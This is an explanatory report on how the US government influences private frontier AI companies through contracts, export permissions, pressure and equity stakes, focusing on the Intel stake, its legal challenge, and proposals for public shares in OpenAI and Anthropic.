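# Government influence over private frontier AI companies in the United States

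## What counts as government influence over a private AI company?

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States. The federal government does not run those companies, and Congress has passed no general law about their most advanced models. But since 2025, federal agencies have become more involved in when a company releases a model, who may use it, and on what terms the company sells it. Agencies buy AI services, grant or withhold export permissions, take shares in technology companies, collect voluntary pledges, and sometimes make requests that a company would lose a lot by refusing. The companies also lobby, donate to politicians, and help write the policies that apply to them.

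### The companies and who controls them

A frontier AI company is a private developer of the most capable general-purpose models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. Since October 2025 that arm has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) then held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. The Foundation still appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Most of the money comes from a few very large backers. In the $122 billion funding round of early 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants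 To Go Public*. OpenAI raised another $15 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

Seven co-founders started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history. Amazon holds 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* notes that none of those shares carries a vote. The founders together own only about 10%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that one special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit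 Trust, elects a majority of the board. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Google and Meta are older public companies that can fund AI from their other businesses. xAI is one of Elon Musk's companies. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, went public in June 2026 and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as key AI competitors in its offering documents. SpaceX now often appears in dealings with the White House where one might expect xAI.

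The size of a shareholding is a poor guide to control. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cannot outvote any other shareholder. The founders' single share carries more votes than all the public shareholders' shares combined. If a government bought shares, its control would likewise depend more on the rights attached to them than on the percentage it owned.

The companies have also made large spending commitments. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a figure of more than $665 billion for OpenAI's spending on chips and data centres. A company with such commitments needs to sell its newest model soon after finishing it, so even a short government delay is costly. David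 Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that investors in these companies should have seen government intervention coming.

### The federal bodies that matter

Much of the policy comes from a small group in the White House. *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* (Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw, 2026) traced a major executive order on AI to Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, her deputy Walker Barrett, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. In October 2026, President Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. (Under a recent order, the administration officially uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.) Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force with three other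 officials, and it reports to Trump and Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). It has 120 days to deliver its report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips and other sensitive technologies may leave the country. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The department also awards subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chipmaking back to the United States.

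The Pentagon influences AI companies primarily as a customer. In July 2025 it announced $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Capacity Media's *Washington's AI alliance*. The General Services Administration does much of the buying for civilian agencies. Treasury's role is less obvious, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the officials leading the work on reviewing new models in the summer of 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law. Congress writes the statutes that all of these bodies act under and approves their funding.

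These bodies do not always want the same thing, so a company may satisfy one and still be in trouble with another. Gold (2026), in *White House to meet with top AI companies*, reported in August that the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court while the White House was working with the company, apparently on good terms, on an executive order and on Anthropic's latest models. People at the AI companies also told Gold that the White House had not named anyone to lead its dealings with them.

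### Ownership, exchange and pressure

A government influences a company when it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise. For example, Anthropic limited its cybersecurity model Mythos to selected partners through a programme of its own. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI said in June 2026 that it would limit its new models to "trusted partners" after requests from American officials. The two decisions look similar from the outside, but only OpenAI's might count as government influence. Even that is uncertain, because OpenAI also ran a trusted-partner programme and might have restricted the models anyway. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve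 releases and that the companies decide their timing and extent.

Influence can come from ownership, from exchange or from pressure.

Owning shares gives the government influence through the rights attached to them. In August 2025 the government converted subsidies for the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake and became its largest shareholder. At US Steel it obtained a golden share, a special share that lets a government veto specified decisions however much of the company it owns. The government used that power in September 2025 to stop the closure of a plant in Illinois. Both cases appear in the Washington Examiner's *List* (2025).

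Exchange means that the company accepts a condition in return for a contract, money or permission. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD, for instance, wanted to sell certain chips to China but needed the government's permission. In August 2025 they agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from those sales, and the administration lifted its controls on the sales.

Pressure is a request, criticism or threat made in place of a legal order. It can be mild, as with the White House accord on safety controls that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism; Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). But a request also gets some of its force from the other powers of the person who makes it, even if that person doesn't mention them. Andrew Ferguson, one leader of the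 Super Intelligence Force, also chairs the FTC, which has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Emil Michael, another leader, is also the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

Real cases often mix the sources of influence. The Intel stake began as an exchange, with subsidies for factories, and ended as ownership. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models led to a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. MLex's *Anthropic confirms official US supply chain risk designation* reported the company's statement acknowledging the designation.

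### How this differs from regulation

Ordinary regulation works through general rules that bind every firm meeting their description. Congress passes a statute, or an agency acting under one publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final version with its reasons. A firm that objects can ask a court to strike the rule down, for example because the agency went beyond what the statute allows.

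The federal government has little regulation specific to frontier AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order came closer, since it led to requirements that developers share safety-test results with the government. Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, and his administration cancelled those requirements, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. In December 2025 he signed another order aimed at blocking state AI regulation. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation.

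The difference is one of degree. A company can sometimes challenge an individual decision in court, as Anthropic has done with its designation. The FTC investigation also targets particular companies, but it applies consumer-protection law that binds every business. The other means differ because officials can use them quickly, on one company, and often without writing down a standard that anyone else could check.

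### Four questions to ask of any lever

1. What law authorises it? A contract condition rests on the government's power to buy, and an export licence on a statute about exports. A telephone call may rest on nothing at all, which leaves a court with no order to review unless the company can show that the call was a threat.
2. Does it bind one firm or all of them? A delay that hits every developer leaves their order in the race roughly as it was. A delay that hits one developer hands its customers to the others.
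3. Are its terms public? The executive order of June 2026 on pre-release review leaves many of the standards classified, and the administration kept the details of the framework to itself. Smaller AI labs were unhappy about that, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported. A firm that cannot read the terms cannot tell whether its rival got better ones.
4. What does the firm lose by refusing? The word "voluntary" settles only whether a legal penalty exists. A firm may still lose a contract, a licence or the goodwill of an official whom it will need next month.

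A hypothetical company, Larkspur, is about to release a new model. A Commerce Department official calls and asks it to wait 45 days while CAISI runs more tests. Larkspur has an application pending with the same department to ship chips to a data centre abroad, which the official does not mention.

No law requires the delay. The request is private and goes only to Larkspur, so its competitors can use the 45 days to win over its customers. Larkspur faces no formal penalty for refusing, but its managers will think about the export licence, whether or not the official meant them to. If Commerce had instead published a rule requiring 45 days of testing for every model above a stated level of capability, Larkspur would wait just as long, but so would its rivals. Its lawyers would also have a written rule to challenge.

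### Influence in the other direction

Companies also change what the government would otherwise do. Several people familiar with the talks told Gold that major AI companies worked closely with the White House on drafting the June order. In May, Freifeld and colleagues had described a plan under which developers would hand over their models 90 days before release. In the order Trump signed, the period is up to 30 days. It is not clear from either report who brought about that change. Some of Trump's populist supporters wanted mandatory tests, and the companies were not alone in wanting a less restrictive approach. But technology executives are among the president's largest donors, and industry advocates told Freifeld and colleagues that they wanted CAISI to have a leading role.

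The government's dependence on a company also gives that company leverage, because a customer that relies on one supplier is badly placed to dictate terms to it and needs time to switch. In June 2026 the Pentagon said that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune.

Even government ownership of a company can create influence in both directions. In June 2026 Trump was discussing voluntary government stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* noted that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. A regulator with that much money in a company might well hesitate to slow it down. Agreement between an agency and a company is therefore weak evidence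 of which one influenced the other.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- January 2025: President Trump repeals it.
- July 2025: The Pentagon announces contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.
- August 2025: The government takes 9.9% of Intel.
- March 2026: The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release.
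- June 2026: The administration temporarily blocks access to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- September 29, 2026: Leading AI companies sign the White House accord on safety controls.
- December 3, 2026: Officials and six signatories set the accord's first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

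## How did the US government become a shareholder in technology companies?

The government's largest shareholding is in Intel, which designs and manufactures computer chips but does not develop frontier AI models. Intel's August 2025 deal with the Commerce Department is the best documented of the government's share deals, and it shows how an agency can take shares in return for money it has already promised.

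Over 90% of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Intel is the only US-headquartered company that can produce advanced chips, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, an analysis by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies. In 2024 the Biden administration made Intel two awards under the CHIPS Act. The first was for up to $7.865 billion in grants for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, which the Commerce Department would pay in instalments as Intel reached agreed milestones. The second was for about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme for making chips for defence and intelligence agencies.

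By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of the factory grants and requested another $850 million it had already earned, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a court filing by a shareholder who wants to undo the deal. The rest of the money looked uncertain because Trump had told Congress in March to get rid of the CHIPS Act. Intel was also short of cash after losing about $19 billion in 2024. On August 18, eleven days after Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, Commerce proposed exchanging the funding for shares (Kasanmascheff, *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*). Intel signed the deal on August 22.

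### The exchange

The agreement covered $8.87 billion. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, it had two parts:

- For the $5.695 billion left of the factory grants, Commerce would receive 274.6 million shares, which works out at $20.74 each.
- For $3.175 billion of Secure Enclave money, Intel would put 158.7 million shares into escrow, at $20.00 each. Commerce receives these shares only as it makes the payments.

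Together, these come to 433.3 million shares at an average price of $20.47. Intel told investors that this was below the market price. A few days later, Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, which would mean a discount of roughly a fifth.

The announced stake of 9.9% is the number of new shares divided by the number that existed before the deal. Including the new shares in the total puts the government's stake closer to 9%, and it has since shrunk. Intel had 4,995 million shares outstanding in January 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), so the 433.3 million shares in the deal were at most 8.7% of the company. Intel (2026) later reported selling another $23 billion of shares to the public, which reduces the percentage further.

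Commerce also does not hold all 433.3 million shares yet. Intel released only about 24 million from escrow in the nine months to September 26, 2026, according to Kasanmascheff. If Secure Enclave payments end early for any reason, Commerce gets half of the shares still in escrow for free and Intel cancels the other half. For example, if 100 million shares remained because the government had not paid the last $2 billion, Commerce would receive 50 million of them free. Paying the $2 billion would bring it only the other 50 million, at an effective $40 each, so in purely financial terms it would do better to withhold the money unless Intel's shares traded above $40.

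### What Commerce can do with its shares

According to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026), Commerce has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's nominees for director and the proposals the board recommends, and against any others. But it can vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement, make it much harder for Intel to keep to it, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. For example, if other shareholders called a vote on unwinding the deal, Commerce could vote against doing so whatever the board recommended.

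This arrangement keeps the government out of ordinary corporate decisions, but it also strengthens Intel's current directors. If the government had 8.7% of the votes and everyone voted, opponents of the board would need almost 55% of the remaining votes to win. Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence over who sits on the board.

Commerce also received a five-year warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. It covers 240.5 million more shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. Commerce can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, the part that manufactures chips. At Intel's share price on December 1, 2026, Commerce would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $15 billion. Intel's other shareholders would bear the difference, because their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. Intel may still sell its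 factories, but the warrant makes a sale expensive for these shareholders, who would have to approve it.

The agreement barely covers informal influence. Before the government owned any Intel shares, Trump demanded a new chief executive. Commerce also still regulates the industry it now invests in. CSIS points to export controls as a possible conflict, since decisions about which chips companies may export can raise or lower the value of the department's holding.

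### What the stake is worth

The share prices in the table come from the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), which strongly criticises the deal. The last column is the difference between the market price and the $20 per share that Commerce would pay, multiplied by the number of shares under the warrant.

| Date | Share price | All 433.3 million shares | Warrant, if Commerce could use it |
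|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (deal price) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| June 30, 2026 (peak) | $142.35 | $61.7 billion | $29.4 billion |
| December 1, 2026 | $62.54 | $27.1 billion | $10.2 billion |

On paper, the government's Intel stake is worth $27.1 billion, about three times what it agreed to pay, for a gain of about $18 billion. About $18.7 billion of the $27.1 billion is in shares that had reached Commerce by late September, which number around 299 million if Intel released none before the turn of the year. The total fell by more than half in five months, and the government will know its actual return only when it sells.

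The government gave something up to get the shares, which weakens the case for a much larger figure. That case is that the government would have paid the grants anyway, so the shares cost it nothing extra and the whole $27.1 billion is a gain. Trump described it roughly this way when he boasted of having paid zero.

### What the government gave up

Most of the conditions on the grants ended when the deal closed on August 27, 2025. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists the changes. Intel no longer had to reach project milestones to receive the factory money, though it certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. It also no longer had to share cash with Commerce if a factory did better than an agreed threshold. Commerce dropped its workforce requirements, except those required by law.

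Some conditions on Intel's awards survived. Intel cannot spend the money on dividends, share buybacks or facilities outside the United States. Limits on expanding in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign organisations also remain. If Intel breaks these rules, Commerce may still be able to reclaim some or all of the money. Roytburg describes the clawback provisions as eliminated, which is true of the old project deadlines but too strong for the award as a whole.

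Replacing the profit-sharing with shares was probably a good trade for the Treasury. Under the grant, the public would have gained only if a particular factory earned unusually large amounts of cash, whereas a shareholder gains whenever the whole company becomes more valuable.

The deal gave the government a financial interest in Intel but did not replace the milestones for building factories. Congress had set aside the money to get chip factories built in the United States, and the old agreement let Commerce suspend payments if Intel missed a project's final deadline. Owning shares doesn't serve the same purpose, because investors might be pleased if Intel spent less on factories. In July 2025, a month before the deal, Intel had said that it was slowing construction in Ohio to match demand. The government also received a warrant that discourages Intel from selling the factories it has.

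Intel got its money sooner and with fewer conditions, but the deal also had drawbacks. Intel (2026) reported a loss of $2.16 a share in the second quarter of 2026, which Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) attributes to a $12.5 billion accounting loss on the shares in escrow. Intel had promised to hand over those shares for $20 each, and they had become worth several times that. The company had also warned that foreign governments might treat it differently with Washington as a major shareholder, which matters because 76% of its 2024 revenue came from outside the United States.

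### Other ways to take a stake

When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government required a golden share, which lets it veto major business decisions, as a condition of the sale. The government can therefore block a decision at US Steel without needing a large financial interest. At Intel, by contrast, it holds ordinary shares on which it could make or lose billions, but it usually has to vote with the board.

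The Pentagon took a third approach with MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of many weapons and electronic devices, and China does over 90% of the refining. In July 2025, the Pentagon invested $400 million and became the company's largest shareholder, with 15%. It also agreed to buy all of the company's magnets for ten years above a guaranteed minimum price, according to *How the Government Invests*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank. The purchase guarantee may matter more to MP Materials than the shares do, because a company with a guaranteed buyer for ten years can borrow and build with much less risk.

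Other deals depend on future events. At the nuclear company Westinghouse, the government can force a stock-market listing if the company's value passes $30 billion. It also has five years to buy 20% of the company at a $17.5 billion discount. At Trilogy Metals, the Pentagon can buy another 3.75% for one cent a share. Options like these let the government wait to see whether a company succeeds before increasing its stake.

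The 2026 stakes in quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to speed up certain calculations, are harder to assess. Commerce announced nine of these deals in one week, and Roytburg describes them as closer to term sheets, the outlines written before a final contract, than to signed agreements. Until there are contracts, nobody outside the negotiations can say whether Commerce will have votes, vetoes or only a share of the profits.

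(The revenue share that Nvidia and AMD accepted on their chip sales to China gives the government income without any ownership.)

### Does any law allow this?

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued Intel's directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026. His case is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf.

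Paisner mainly argues that no law lets the government acquire Intel stock. Congress created the CHIPS Act fund to pay for grants and loan guarantees, and the act does not mention shares. In his view, only Congress can make the government part-owner of a publicly traded company, so the contract is void and Intel must cancel the shares.

Commerce replies that the act lets it "enter into ... transactions as may be necessary", including transactions in which the form of payment is unspecified, according to the Los Angeles Times. The dispute is over whether this general clause allows Commerce to take shares. Commerce plainly needs some freedom to write contracts for a $52 billion programme, and that freedom might include setting a condition that gives taxpayers a return. But Congress has given explicit permission when it wanted an agency to own shares, as it did in 2018 for the Development Finance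 Corporation, a federal body that invests mainly in projects abroad. That permission would have been largely unnecessary if a general power to make transactions were enough. This seems to favour Paisner, though courts do not always read statutes that way.

He also argues that Intel received nothing meaningful in return, because Commerce paid only what it already owed. This is convincing for the $850 million that Intel had earned by June, but less so for much of the remaining factory money, because the deal removed milestones that Intel had not yet reached.

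The suit has also made public some of what happened before the signing. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) quotes court documents that include Intel's notes of a call between its finance chief and David Shapiro, a Commerce lawyer. According to the notes, Shapiro told the finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. Minutes of a board meeting record that the directors found the terms unattractive in their current form, but they approved the deal two days later.

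Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers say that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The size of the warrant gives their account some support. According to the Los Angeles Times, Commerce asked in its August 20 term sheet for the right to buy another 9.9% of Intel. The final agreement gave it the right to buy about half that. Intel could still have felt unable to refuse the deal, even if it was able to bargain over the details.

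Paisner accuses the directors of gaining personally from Commerce's promise to vote with them, and says they could have issued non-voting shares instead. He also says their law firm, Skadden, had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work to causes the administration supports.

No court has yet decided whether the deal was lawful. Commerce moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware on April 10, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel has asked the judge to dismiss it, and Stan lists the next hearing for December 10, 2026. A shareholder normally has to ask the board to sue before suing on the company's behalf. Paisner did not ask, arguing that directors who had approved the deal and feared the president could not judge the request fairly. If the judge disagrees, the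 case could end without a ruling on the question of authority.

In August 2025, Intel told investors that any branch of government might later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". Companies routinely list remote risks in such notices, so this is weak evidence that Intel doubted the deal, but Intel did warn investors of the problem in the deal's first week.

### Keeping track of the portfolio

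Intel is now one of the government's many holdings. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts thirty deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025, and Roytburg reported the same totals in July 2026. The Commerce Department took part in seventeen deals, the Pentagon in seven, the Development Finance Corporation in six and the Energy Department in two. These add up to thirty-two, presumably because some deals involve more than one agency. An earlier Council analysis had counted sixteen deals.

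The $26.7 billion is the value of the investments as the government announced them. The Intel investment makes up about a third of it. The figure is not adjusted for changes in share prices, and it includes quantum deals that may never become contracts, so it measures how much the government has said it will invest more than the value of what it owns.

A think tank keeps this count because the government publishes no single list of its holdings. A Treasury spokesperson told Roytburg that agencies report their stakes "in different ways" depending on the law used for each one. Intel has to file its agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. Private companies such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements and the chip-equipment developer xLight do not have to, so the public depends on what they or the agencies choose to announce.

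The federal budget also shows little about how these investments perform. According to research by William Henagan of the Council on Foreign Relations, Congress and the agencies designed its rules mostly for grants and loans, so share purchases are recorded as spending, with little accounting for returns. Roytburg concludes that the rise in the Intel stake's value, to $42 billion by July, appears in no budget document. A loss would be just as hard to find, and Congress might learn of an agency's poor investment only when the shares were sold.

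Ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had helped push up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets. Still, Trump can affect Intel's business through the agencies he directs, and he stands to gain personally if its shares rise.

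### The rescues of 2008

The federal government has owned large stakes in companies before. During the financial crisis that began in 2008, it rescued the carmaker General Motors and the insurer AIG, which were close to collapse, and took large shareholdings in both. It planned to sell the shares once the companies had recovered. It sold the last of its AIG shares in 2012 and the last of its General Motors shares in 2013.

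Congress had also voted for the main rescue fund, the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program. It gave the fund a special inspector general who reported every quarter, a separate oversight panel and regular audits. Even so, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what the recipients did with the money. The deals since 2025 have no comparable oversight system.

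CSIS sees the new stakes as a deliberate attempt to build industries that the United States needs, whereas the 2008 programme was a bailout. The contrast is less clear for Intel, which was losing billions and needed the cash. But its agreement contains no plan for the government to give up its stake. The Commerce Department had to keep its shares for the first year. Since August 2026 it has been free to sell them in offerings to a wide group of investors, but it has no deadline for doing so. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, called the Intel stake "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a permanent state investment fund like those many other countries have.

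## Would the government own part of the leading AI developers, and what would that change?

The government got its Intel shares in exchange for grants it had already awarded. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier AI companies have no comparable grants to exchange, so the government would have to buy their shares, take them as a tax or accept them as a gift. Politicians and AI executives have proposed the last two options. By early December 2026, no frontier AI company had announced a deal.

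### The proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched Trump on giving the government shares in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. A person familiar with the pitch told reporters that it called for AI companies to donate shares to start a joint fund, according to the Miami Herald. In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper calling for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings.

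The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had held early-stage talks about giving the government 5% of its shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage. The shares would go to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

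Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the government to own half of each company, a stake ten times as large. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in newly issued stock, until the Treasury holds half of every class of their shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, and its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If the company later issued more shares, even to pay its staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

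The tax would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Meta, would have 90 days to split off their AI work. A seven-member commission would vote the Treasury's shares and send as many directors to each board as those votes allowed. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them.

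Two cabinet members disagreed about where any shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, according to Semafor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund.

| Proposal | Public share | Who would hold the shares | Who would vote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 5% of each leading developer | A fund like Alaska's | Not settled |
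| Sanders | 50% of each company, in every share class | A Treasury trust fund | An independent commission |
| Bessent | Not settled | Trump Accounts | Not settled |
| Lutnick | Not settled | A sovereign wealth fund | Not settled |

The choice between Bessent's design and Lutnick's affects both who gets the money and how much voting power the government has. A sovereign wealth fund would make the government a large, permanent shareholder. If the shares were held in millions of children's accounts, the government might have no votes, depending on who managed the accounts.

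### How companies and the president responded

On June 5, Trump said a public partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). That morning, his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had attacked Sanders's plan as nationalisation that would fuse companies with the government.

Most of the industry was unenthusiastic. Executives at Microsoft and Meta rebuffed the idea in June, and one AI lobbyist told Semafor that even the companies that praised it would not seriously pursue it. When the 5% figure came out, none of Google, Meta or Anthropic had indicated it would match OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in the company. But Anthropic did not oppose public ownership in principle, and its June policy paper mentioned sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts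 for citizens.

In an interview with TIME magazine on September 28, Trump said he would not nationalise the frontier developers. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

By December, Trump had privately raised the idea of a government stake in Nvidia, but not with the company, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use. In late November, Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The count of 41 comes from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

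The president likes the idea of government stakes in AI developers, but he did not lay out a plan in his comments to TIME. Only one developer has offered shares.

### What a stake would pay

A $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI is worth about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million residents of the United States. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, it would distribute $1.7 billion, or about $5 per person.

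OpenAI has since become more valuable. At its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $62.5 billion, or $184 per resident, and would pay each resident about $7 a year. If Anthropic also gave 5%, the yearly payment would rise to about $19, based on Anthropic's value of about $2 trillion when it began trading.

Including many more companies changes the result. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the council's Sebastian Mallaby imagined the government taking 5% of the twelve largest American companies that could be counted as AI companies, including Apple. He divided the shares among everyone under 18 and got a little less than $20,000 per child. There are about 73 million children, so sharing the same money among all residents would give each at most $4,300, and about $170 a year. Mallaby thought even the amount per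 child would be too little to make up for a badly damaged job market.

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his fund would be worth $7 trillion, or more than $20,000 per resident. The bill sets the payout at 5%, which gives the payment of just over $1,000 a year that Sanders advertises; at 4% it would be about $820. The estimate uses current valuations, but investors would probably value the companies less once a public commission had half the votes.

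A fund also needs cash to pay anyone. Alaska's fund receives oil money every year, whereas fast-growing AI companies tend to spend what they earn. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he did not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to Lichtenberg.

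A small fund could sell shares to fund its payouts. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and paid out 4% of that stake's value each year, it would need to sell only 0.2% of the company annually, which should be easy once OpenAI is listed on a stock exchange. Sanders's fund would need about $350 billion a year. His bill bars payouts that require selling shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends, which many of these companies do not pay. The commission could push them to start, but they would then have less to spend on research and computing.

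### What control a stake would bring

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows that a shareholder can invest a very large sum and get little control. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express. The founders' special Class F share has the rest. They hold it through their own company, and each founder still in that company gets one vote on how to use it.

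The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over a majority of the board comes from a separate Class T share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the founders' 50.1% also counts in elections for the remaining directors. Public shareholders therefore cannot choose any director without the founders' agreement.

If the government owned 5% of the Class A shares, it would cast about 2.5% of the general votes and have no say over the trust's directors. Anthropic could also give it non-voting shares, like those Amazon and Google hold. The value of the government's stake would still rise and fall with the company's value.

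OpenAI's structure has a similar effect, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. A 5% stake there would give the government influence over the board only if it also negotiated for rights such as a board seat, access to internal information or a golden share.

Sanders wrote his bill to stop companies from keeping control this way. Because the Treasury would receive half of every class of stock, Anthropic would apparently have to issue it a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The founders and the commission might then split the 50.1% equally, and the commission and the trust would have to agree on a majority of the directors. With half the votes, the commission could block almost any shareholder proposal, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

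The government also has influence that doesn't depend on owning shares. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, even though the government owned none of the company. If an administration mainly wants to affect when models come out, a 5% stake would add little to its existing power. A stake would do more to change what the government wants for the company.

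### Shares or taxes?

The best argument for public ownership is that if AI replaces a lot of human work, income would move from workers to the owners of AI companies, and most Americans own few shares. Mallaby notes that the richest 1% hold nearly a third of American wealth and the poorer half about 2.5%. Sanders adds that the companies, mostly without paying, trained their models on writing, art and code that the public produced.

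Both points support sharing the gains, but neither requires the government to own shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston, who wrote that the government should "JUST. TAX. THEM." It also mentions proposals to tax AI output or take a percentage of pre-tax profits. A tax would be simpler and would produce cash the government could pay out straight away.

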